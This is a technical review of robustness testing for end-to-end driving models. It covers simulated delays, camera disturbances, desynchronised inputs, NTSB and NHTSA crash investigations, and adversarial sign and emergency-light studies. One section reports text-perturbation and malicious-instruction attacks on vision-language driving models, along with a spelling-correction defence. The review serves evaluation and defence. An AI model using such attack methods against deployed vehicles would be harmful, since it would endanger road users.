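Many closed-loop tests ignore the model's computation time. The simulator pauses until the model returns a command, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* identifies this as a limitation of Bench2Drive.

*SWIFT* (2026) added the delay artificially. The model received the images and the car's speed at one moment, and CARLA applied the resulting command 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds later. Until then, the car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings. *SWIFT* tested each delay in 660 runs, using 220 routes with three random seeds. The driving score, out of 100, was 50.2 with a delay of 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with a delay of 1,000 milliseconds, where only six runs succeeded. *SWIFT* concludes that closed-loop driving requires a delay of no more than about 100 milliseconds. The results show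 that 500 milliseconds is too long for this model, but *SWIFT* tested no delays between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so the acceptable limit could lie anywhere in that range.

In the running example, an extra delay of 500 milliseconds raises the limit distance from 21.6 m to 29.1 m, nearly all of the 30 m available. An extra delay of 1 second raises it to 36.6 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

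These figures depend on speed, because the harm comes from the distance the car covers during the delay. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) tested delays of up to 300 milliseconds in a simulation of a miniature car. At 0.15 m/s, the miniature car moves less than 5 cm in 300 milliseconds, whereas a car at 15 m/s moves 4.5 m. The paper states that its results hold only for the speed tested, and that a constant delay differs from one that comes in bursts. A tester should therefore compare the acceptable delay with the longest delays the hardware produces rather than the typical delay.

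### Camera disturbances that come and go

Disturbances often affect only some camera frames. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how often a disturbance has to occur before it impairs driving. They ran two driving policies, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route with dense traffic in CARLA. Both policies combine cameras with lidar, but the tests disturbed only the cameras. The first disturbance was blur, which sound waves can cause by interfering with a camera's image stabiliser. The second added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference. The third changed each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 steps out of 255, in patterns designed to make object detectors report objects that don't exist.

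The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route scores 60 after one such collision and 36 after two. Blur gave the clearest results:

| Blurred frames, at 20 frames a second | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
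| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With constant blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. When fewer than two frames a second were blurred, it still had two collisions. This is surprising, because the car covers very little distance in one 0.05-second frame, and 10 clear frames follow before the next blurred one. Either a blurred frame affects the policy's commands for longer than it lasts, or the two collisions were partly bad luck.

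The results for the other disturbances suggest that luck had a large effect. Transfuser scored 69.9 with medium-strength coloured strips on every frame, 100 with strips on every fourth frame, and only 21.6 with strips on every 11th. Interfuser reached 100 in three of the nine tests with strips, well above its score with clean images. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip happens to cover something important, and they acknowledge that the simulation is partly random. They appear to have run each setting only once, so a single chance collision could lower a score by 40 points. Chance could therefore explain the differences between the milder settings, but the collapse under constant blur is too large to explain this way.

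Interfuser's performance dropped less than Transfuser's in most settings, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, which restricts the commands the policy can give. This is plausible, but the two policies also differ in other ways, and running Interfuser with the controller switched off would be a better test. The controller also made Interfuser stop unnecessarily on clean images, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

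The study also presents AD², a detector for disturbed images. It takes the left, centre and right camera images from two successive frames and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the network checks whether the three overlapping views agree, and another checks whether the two frames are consistent with each other. The detector then labels the input as "benign" or as one of the three disturbances. It was 100% accurate on 4,450 test samples from a route that was not in the training data, and it took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

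However, the AD² detector was trained on the same three disturbances used in the test, so it might miss a new kind. When Sahu and colleagues tried a method that detects unusual images without training on the disturbances, it clearly separated only blurred images from normal ones. They also did not test the detector against attackers who know about it or connect it to a car, so the study does not show whether it would prevent collisions.

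The false alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

Weather and dirt can disturb the camera for a whole drive. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares a driving model with a fine-tuned version of it, using three closed-loop runs per condition. Both versions completed all three runs in normal conditions. With mud, sun or raindrops, the original model failed all nine runs by colliding or oversteering, while the fine-tuned one completed all nine. The original model's steering was smoother in mud than in normal conditions, with an average jitter of 0.27 compared with 0.64, so measuring smoothness alone would not have revealed its failures in mud.

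### Inputs from different moments

A policy that combines several sensors relies on all of them describing the same moment. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, tested policies when this condition fails. The policies received a camera image and numbers for the car's speed and planned route. An adversary could replace either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier, so both inputs were genuine readings but no longer matched. For example, if the image is one second old and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, an obstacle 22 m away appears to be 37 m away. Braking at 3.8 m/s² would be enough at the apparent distance, but the car needs 7.8 m/s² at the true one.

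The adversary is also a learned policy. It observes the driving policy's inputs and commands, chooses which input to delay and when, and earns a reward if a collision follows. It could delay an input up to 30 times in each episode of at most 50 steps. Xiong and Chang compared it with randomly timed delays and with optimised noise, using five sets of 50 episodes in dense CARLA traffic. Two of the driving policies were trained with the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and SAC. The third was trained with DARRL, a method meant to protect policies against perturbed observations, which Xiong and Chang reimplemented for CARLA.

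| Disturbance | Collisions, PPO | Collisions, SAC | Collisions, DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One input delayed at random times | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Both inputs delayed at random times | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Optimised noise | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Delays chosen by the adversary | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

For PPO, the adversary, which chose when to delay an input and which one, caused about three times as many collisions as random delays of both inputs, while using fewer delays per episode (24 instead of 29). With 250 episodes per condition, this difference is more than six times its standard error. The fall from 6.8% to 4.0% with random delays of one input could be due to chance, as could the difference between 16.8% and 18.2% for SAC. DARRL was most vulnerable to optimised noise, so a policy's resistance to one kind of perturbation is weak evidence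 that it will resist another.

The adversary delayed an input in about half of the steps or more, which is a severe disturbance. The results show that testing with random timing faults can badly underestimate the worst case, but they do not show how often a real car's sensors would lose synchronization at harmful moments.

Xiong and Chang also tested a policy based on a vision-language model. Its collision rate was 62% with the learned adversary and at most 2% in every other condition. This result needs replication because the reported spreads in the number of delays are almost identical to those for PPO, and one of them is given for an average of exactly 30. Since 30 is the maximum, that spread should be zero.

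### Small changes in wording

Some driving models also take text as input. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. The newer one, Alpamayo 1.5, has additional training by reinforcement learning. They altered the text with unusual capitals, scrambled words or wrong characters, but kept its meaning and left the camera images unchanged.

In the open-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried up to 100 altered texts on each of 195 recorded scenes. They found one that raised the average path error by more than 1 m in 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5. In the closed-loop test, on 50 clips, they used a new random alteration each time the model ran instead of searching for harmful ones. The cars still strayed over 1 m farther from the recorded path than in the undisturbed run in 58% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 34%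 for Alpamayo 1.5. At the study's standard threshold of 0.5 m, the figures were 72% and 48%, and at 3 m they were 32% and 20%.

These higher rates suggest that small deviations build up, but part of the difference may be due to chance, since both the models and the simulator vary between runs. Teymoorianfard and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the deviation of an undisturbed run, but that run also varies, so two runs with identical text could still end up more than half a metre apart. Comparing pairs of undisturbed runs would show how often this happens.

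Few of the deviations led to a crash. Attacks on Alpamayo 1's path counted as successful in up to 36 of the 50 clips, but the number of clips with a collision rose by only three or four. If four clips gained a collision and none lost one, all four changes would still go the same way by chance one time in eight. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with unaltered text, and some of the alterations made it do so less often. An attack can therefore succeed on many clips and still have little effect on safety. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging plans by whether a departure from an expert's path introduces new unsafe behaviour.

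The models' written explanations changed much more often than the paths. In the open-loop test, the search found a text that changed the overall meaning of Alpamayo 1's explanation in 84% of scenes. But large changes in the explanation often came with little change in the path, and the reverse also happened. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a closer link between the two when they altered the camera images. These results need not conflict, because fog or noise can hide something that matters to both the explanation and the path, while a misspelled word cannot. Testers should not use a stable explanation as evidence of a stable path.

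Plainly written malicious instructions had little effect, with path errors of 0.84 to 0.88 m compared with 0.93 m for neutral text. When a simple program removed odd characters and corrected spelling before the text reached the model, the search could change the explanation in 43% of scenes, down from 84%.

### Where simulations mislead

A policy trained on real images may fail in simulation because simulated images look different. Testers can reduce this problem by first making the rendered images resemble the policy's training images, as the miniature-car study did with a conversion program. They should also run every scene without a perturbation. If the policy already drives badly then, as Alpamayo 1.5 did when it left the road, the test provides little evidence about the perturbation's effect.

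The bias can also inflate scores. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* points out that models tested on Bench2Drive have already trained in some of the same simulated towns. They may therefore score higher than they would in an unfamiliar town.

Most of these studies test a policy without the separate safety systems of a production car. In the running example, an emergency brake that uses radar and brakes fully at 22 m would prevent the collision however many camera frames the policy misses, but one that uses the same disturbed camera might not. Running the scenes both with and without the safety system shows how often the policy depends on it and which collisions remain. Tests on commercial cars always include these systems, which makes it harder to tell which part prevented a crash.

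Errors in the scoring software can also distort the results. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score used the wrong sampling rate and the wrong units for angles, among other mistakes. These mistakes inflated the measured jerkiness so much that normal driving could fail limits that a human driver would meet. Comparing perturbed and unperturbed runs does not solve this, because a segment that already fails without the perturbation gets the same result when the perturbation makes the driving worse.

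### How many runs are enough

A test without a single crash still leaves room for a substantial crash rate. If a car crashes with probability p in each run, the probability of no crash in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n

A driving policy that doesn't crash in 300 runs could still have a crash rate of about 1%. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 12 runs per configuration. If none of the 12 ended in a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 22%. After three runs without a crash, the number used in the tests with mud and raindrops, it could be as high as 63%.

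Detecting an increase in the crash rate takes more runs than showing that the rate is low. A tester needs about 430 runs with the perturbation and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the perturbation doubles the crash rate from 5% to 10%. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs in each group.

The runs also have to be independent. The 660 runs per delay in *SWIFT* cover only 220 routes. Repeating a route shows how much the result varies by chance but adds no new traffic situations. If a policy always fails at a kind of junction that none of the routes contain, more repetitions will not reveal the failure.

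Testers need fewer runs if they use the same routes and random seeds with and without the perturbation and compare only the routes where the outcome changed. Suppose that 10 of 220 routes change from safe to crash and two change from crash to safe. If the perturbation had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The matching is imperfect because a slightly different command can change how the surrounding traffic behaves for the rest of the run.

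A crash rate from such a test cannot be converted directly into a crash rate on the road. Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 m long, and each contains one dangerous situation. Three hundred of them cover only 45 km but contain far more hazards than 45 km of ordinary driving. To estimate crashes per kilometre on the road, the tester also has to know how often each hazard occurs in traffic and how often the perturbation coincides with it.

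Recording how close each run came to a crash gives more information than only counting crashes. In the running example, a run with no missed frames and a run with five both count as safe, although the car in the second run has to brake almost as hard as it can.

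## Checking the results against real vehicles

Crash investigations, owners' complaints and tests on production cars provide evidence about complete vehicles, including the emergency brakes and human drivers that most simulations leave out. They rarely include a controlled comparison, in which one input changes slightly and everything else stays the same, so investigators have to look for indirect signs of sensitivity. These signs include an output that keeps changing while the object in front of the car stays the same, braking with nothing in the lane, and failing to react to an obstacle that the sensors could detect. All of these can have other causes, such as a wrong speed limit in the map or a deliberate design rule, and investigators usually need the vehicle's internal records to identify the cause.

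### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the vehicle's recordings and published the system's outputs from the last seconds before the crash, so outsiders can follow its internal decisions. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

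| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
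| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the Volvo's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves only 14 cm in a tenth of a second but 1.4 m in a second, so the discarded positions were the best evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road.

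The alternating labels are a sign of brittleness, because the woman and her bicycle stayed the same throughout. Because of the rule for discarding positions, this oversensitivity then led to a failure to react. The published timeline does not show how much the lidar data changed at each switch, so nobody can calculate sensitivity from it.

The lost time left the Volvo unable to stop before the collision. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still 74 m away and could have stopped by braking at about 3.5 m/s², even with the half-second delay of the running example and the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained. Stopping in that distance would have taken more than 8 m/s² even without a delay, and the system could brake at no more than 7 m/s².

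The NTSB also names faults that a steadier classification would not have corrected:

- The developers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the system did not assign the goal of crossing there.
- After recognising an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert her during that second.
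- If its maximum braking could not prevent a collision, the system slowed down only gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact speed. The Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph.
- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In simulations by Volvo, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
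- The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds, while her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had stopped using a second operator and rarely checked the videos of its operators.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to consider that people may cross away from a crosswalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software detected the woman from 88 m and avoided hitting her. Because the new software combined several changes, this result does not show the effect of keeping the positions alone. Rerunning the old software with only that change would better test its effect.

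### Unexpected braking

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms. A risk estimate that rises too easily makes a car brake without cause, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating phantom braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act.

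The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or about one for every 27 cars. Drivers had sent 1,182 complaints directly to NHTSA. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², about what the car in the running example needs at 40 m from the obstacle.

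A shadow that triggers this much braking would be a clear case of brittleness, but the complaints show only what the drivers saw and felt, not what the system detected. NHTSA also noticed that some of Tesla's data coincided with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This fits the idea that radar had corrected false detections by the cameras, but the timing does not prove it.

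NHTSA found no collisions and cited the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case. The cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. But the margin can be small. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a one-second gap, and the front car loses 20 mph evenly over three seconds while the driver behind does not react. The gap shrinks from 30 m to 17 m, and the second car closes the rest in less than two more seconds unless one of the drivers responds.

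Reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, which may explain part of the fall. But NHTSA found that complaints rose with publicity, including news coverage and the opening of the investigation. The number of complaints therefore depends on how many drivers decide to report as well as on how often the cars brake. NHTSA adds that closing the case does not mean it has ruled out a safety defect.

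A false alarm could be far more dangerous if it made a car stop in traffic. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary from the public crash reports, so these cases are not evidence of an over-sensitive risk estimate.

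Regulators can also test for false alarms. In 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate on the road in one false-activation test and between two parked cars in the other. In both tests, the emergency braking system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. These tests discourage carmakers from passing the standard's collision tests with a system that brakes too readily.

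However, two scenes cannot show how often a system brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, and neither tests for shadows. The standard also would not cover the Tesla complaints, because they concern cruise control and driver assistance, which NHTSA treats as separate from emergency braking.

The standard may not take effect in its present form. A later amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test. Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. But Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply.

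### Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

NHTSA's other major Tesla investigation in this area concerns cars that failed to react. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility while Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, was in use. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

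Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone. A separate program, the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this program either missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in all of them Full Self-Driving lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

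Glare or dust can change much of an image and remove the evidence that a vehicle is there, so these failures have little to do with small perturbations. Smoothing cannot restore the missing evidence, so the car has to slow down, as it should in fog. With the half-second delay and maximum braking of the running example, a car that can detect obstacles only up to 30 m ahead can stop in time from speeds up to 18 m/s. If glare cuts the detection distance to 15 m, the maximum safe speed falls to 12 m/s.

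A warning helps only if it comes early enough. Suppose the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the warning. At 15 m/s, the car travels 22.5 m in that time and needs another 14.1 m to stop, so the warning has to come at least 2.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

Tesla started work on an update to the program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had received the update, and it planned to examine six more incidents.

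On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers to several of them would supply figures that the calculation above has to assume, such as how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver. NHTSA also asked for documents related to an internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its answers to eight of the questions. The investigation could eventually lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to TTNews's *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

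### Altered traffic signs

Tests on production cars allow the controlled comparisons that crash records lack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods of hiding a traffic sign from detection with a printed pattern. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and four cars from popular brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the patterns on two publicly available object detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

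The tests covered 30 combinations of method, public detector, car and type of sign. For each combination, the car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph in a rooftop car park. An attack counted as successful if the car did not show the sign on its display when it should have. Unaltered signs appeared on the display every time.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors other than the one used to design the pattern. Success on one car is weak evidence about others. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the four cars, although its developers had reported success on a commercial vehicle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistently fooling a commercial system.

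Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If there are n independent chances and the attack works with probability p at each, the sign stays hidden with probability

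pⁿ

For p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is only 35%. Making the car detect a sign that does not exist is easier, because one false detection is enough. The probability is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 65% for p = 0.1 and n = 10. In practice, successes in different frames are not independent, since a pattern that works from 20 m will probably also work from 19 m, so memory has a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Still, a success rate averaged over single frames can overstate or understate how often an attack would succeed against the car.

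However, memory cannot explain which cars resisted, because the only car without a lasting memory for signs resisted every attack, and the only car fooled had such a memory. A more likely explanation is that the cars' own networks differ from the public detectors. Bouzidi and colleagues found the same with planners, where perturbations optimised for one design had almost no effect on another.

The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with 3.3 seconds at 15 m/s, so the car has almost seven times as many chances to detect the sign. The attackers also lacked access to the cars' networks, and attackers with access could probably do better. Three runs are too few to rule out a high success rate for any one combination. The 28 unsuccessful combinations together are good evidence that these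 patterns rarely transfer, but they don't show that any particular car is safe from them.

### Flashing emergency lights

Emergency lights are a disturbance that cars meet on ordinary roads. By 2025, there were 16 documented cases of Teslas on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, hitting parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the flashing lights could be part of the reason. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car fitted with blue and red lights, first with the lights off and then on, and ran four widely used object detectors on the video.

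The detectors recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 0.4 when the lights were on. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. The effect also appeared with six other driver-assistance cameras and was strongest in the dark.

The timing is good evidence that the flashes caused the drops. In another recording, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor in the laboratory measured the lights flashing at the same frequency. The size of the effect depended on the lights. One detector's confidence in recognising the car was at least 0.9 in 90% of frames with a blue set, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a blue and red set.

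Feldman and colleagues built a program that removes some of the glare and adds a second detector trained on images with emergency lights. On videos of real emergency vehicles, it raised the lowest confidence of two detectors by 0.33. The program recovered part of the lost confidence from the same images, so the flashes, unlike dense fog, apparently left enough of the car visible to detect. The original drops were therefore at least partly due to brittleness.

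Whether such drops cause a crash depends on how the rest of the system uses the detections. If a detector misses the car in 20% of frames, and the misses come in one block per flash, each block lasts about 0.15 seconds. In the running example, a car that first detects the obstacle at 30 m can miss it for five frames, or half a second, and still stop. But a system that needs one second of unbroken detections before braking would never brake, because each flash would restart the count. Reclassification similarly erased the tracked path in Tempe. Feldman and colleagues also added three standard tracking programs to one of the detectors, but none made up for the missed detections.

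The study tested public detectors, not Tesla's own software, and the cars in the tests were not driving themselves. It therefore shows that emergency lights can disturb this type of detector, but not that they caused the 16 crashes. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause of those crashes. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

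This study and the sign tests show why laboratory success rates are a poor guide to results on production cars. The sign patterns depended on the detector used to design them and seldom transferred. The lights disturbed every detector tested even though nobody had optimised them, so they are more likely to affect a car whose software is unknown, but only a test with the complete car could confirm this.

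### Limits of field data

Carmakers rarely publish the internal scores that would show whether a small change in the input caused a sharp response. US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash. But Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions limit what the public can learn from these records. Even if a system was engaged, it may not have caused the crash.

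Mileage data are also missing. Two US senators complain in a June 2026 letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. Without such figures, the nine crashes in poor visibility do not give a crash rate. The rate would be 9 per million miles if Full Self-Driving had covered 1 million miles in such conditions, but 0.09 if it had covered 100 million. The US average is about two. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many of the miles had glare or fog.

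Some crashes are also missing from the count. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash only if Full Self-Driving was active within the five seconds before it. If a driver takes over because the car is heading for danger and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figures leave the crash out, although it falls within NHTSA's 30-second limit.

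The letter makes a political case for stricter reporting and relies heavily on a Reuters investigation, but its objections to Tesla's comparisons are sound. According to the senators, Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag inflated with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the much older average US car. Both choices make the system look safer than a like-for-like comparison would.

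The most serious omission for studying sensitivity is near misses, because most sharp responses do not end in a crash. The reporting rules do not cover a car that brakes for a shadow and continues, or one that notices a pedestrian late but does not hit her. An investigator who has the recorded images and the car's software can replay the seconds before such an event with slightly altered inputs. If the car no longer brakes when the shadow is a little lighter, the risk estimate was too sensitive to small changes. If it still brakes under every small change, the investigator should look for another cause, such as a wrong speed limit in the map.

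## Deciding whether a sharp response is a safety problem

Replaying an event with slightly altered inputs can show that a model responds too sharply. To decide whether this makes the car dangerous, a tester has to answer five questions:

1. Does the change in the input alter the correct answer?
2. Does the output change by more, or by less, than mechanics and sensor noise justify?
3. Does the wrong output lead to an unsafe action?
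4. Do later frames correct the action in time?
5. How often do such inputs occur on the road?

If the change in a model's output matches the change in the correct output, the response needs no further investigation. A response that is too large or too small is a fault, but it is a safety problem only if it can cause harm often enough to matter.

### Three cases from the running example

In each of these cases, the car travels at 15 m/s and the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The predictor outputs the probability of a crash if the car brakes fully as soon as it can.

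| Change in the observation | Correct risk | Model's score | Excess response | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap falls from 21.61 to 21.51 m | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0 | Correct |
| Gap falls from 40.0 to 39.9 m | 0 to 0 | 0.10 to 0.70 | +0.60 | Brittle |
| Pedestrian steps into the empty lane, 21 m ahead | 0 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.07 | −0.85 | Missing reaction |

Near 21.56 m, the risk score changes by 0.08 over 10 cm. That is the steepest change possible given the sensor noise, and the correct risk changes by the same amount. If the system warns the driver at a score of 0.5, the warning switches on between the two readings. That would be too late for a first warning, but smoothing the score would not help, because either the threshold is too high or the policy should have started braking much earlier.

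At 40 m, the limit distance is 18 m away, or 37 standard deviations, so even the original score of 0.10 is too high. The danger of the jump depends on what the score controls and how long the jump lasts. Suppose a score above 0.5 triggers braking at 8 m/s². If the score drops again after one frame of 0.1 seconds, the car slows by only 0.8 m/s. If the score stays high, the car stops within 14 m. A driver following 15 m behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, would hit the car at about 11 m/s.

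In the pedestrian case, the car has probably already passed the point where it could stop, so reacting to later frames can only reduce the impact speed. If the pedestrian stepped out 30 m ahead instead, a risk score that barely changed would be correct, because the car could still stop by braking fully. But the required braking would rise from 0 to 5 m/s², so if the planned path stayed the same, the planner would have failed to react. The tester therefore has to check the planned path as well as the risk score.

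A test that only limited the change in output to 0.05 would reject the correct response and accept the missing reaction.

Time to collision is a poor way to select the pedestrians a car should react to. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, it flagged only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical in simulated traffic. The labels are deliberately cautious to allow for sudden changes of direction, so many of the other 97% were probably in no immediate danger. But a tester who relied on this metric would still leave out people who could step into the car's path.

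To estimate how often a fault would cause harm, the tester multiplies the frequency of the input by the probability of each later step. Suppose a certain kind of shadow occurs once every 1,000 km. One in ten of these shadows makes the score jump, one jump in 100 lasts long enough to cause hard braking, and in one in ten of those cases the vehicle behind can't stop. The result is one crash every 10 million km, which would add about 8% to the US average of two collisions per million miles. The steps may be related, since drivers follow more closely in dense traffic, so each probability has to be measured in situations where the earlier steps have already happened. An attacker chooses the time and place, so this calculation doesn't work for a deliberate attack, and the tester has to consider how difficult the attack would be instead.

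### Inserting an obstacle into a real scene

In a paired test of a camera-based model, a tester adds or removes one object in a recorded scene so that the original and edited images clearly require different plans. The model plans from each image. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the plans is due to the object.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) applies this method to 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset. The car travels at 5 to 40 km/h in these scenes. A program inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at the point the car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later in the recording, so a car that drove on as recorded would hit the object.

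The program renders the object into the camera views and earlier frames that the model receives, hides the parts that real objects would cover, and adds a shadow. All other pixels stay the same. A separate object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the front-camera images where it should have been visible.

These situations differ greatly in difficulty. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes without delay would have to decelerate at 11 m/s², which is impossible, to stop for a stationary object 0.5 seconds away. For an object 2 seconds away, it needs only 2.8 m/s², or 3.7 m/s² with the half-second delay of the running example.

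Theodoridis and colleagues count a plan as safe if its first four seconds contain no collision for which the car is at fault. In the NAVSIM scenes, the plan must also stay on the drivable area. They define the edit effect as

edit effect = safe share of plans made with the object visible − safe share of plans made without it

Both sets of plans are scored in the scene that contains the object, so the second term measures how well the model would have done if it had not reacted. This baseline is needed because a plan can miss the object by luck. At 2 seconds in the NAVSIM scenes, 52% of Alpamayo 2's plans avoided the standing pedestrian, but so did 43% of the plans it made without the pedestrian in the images.

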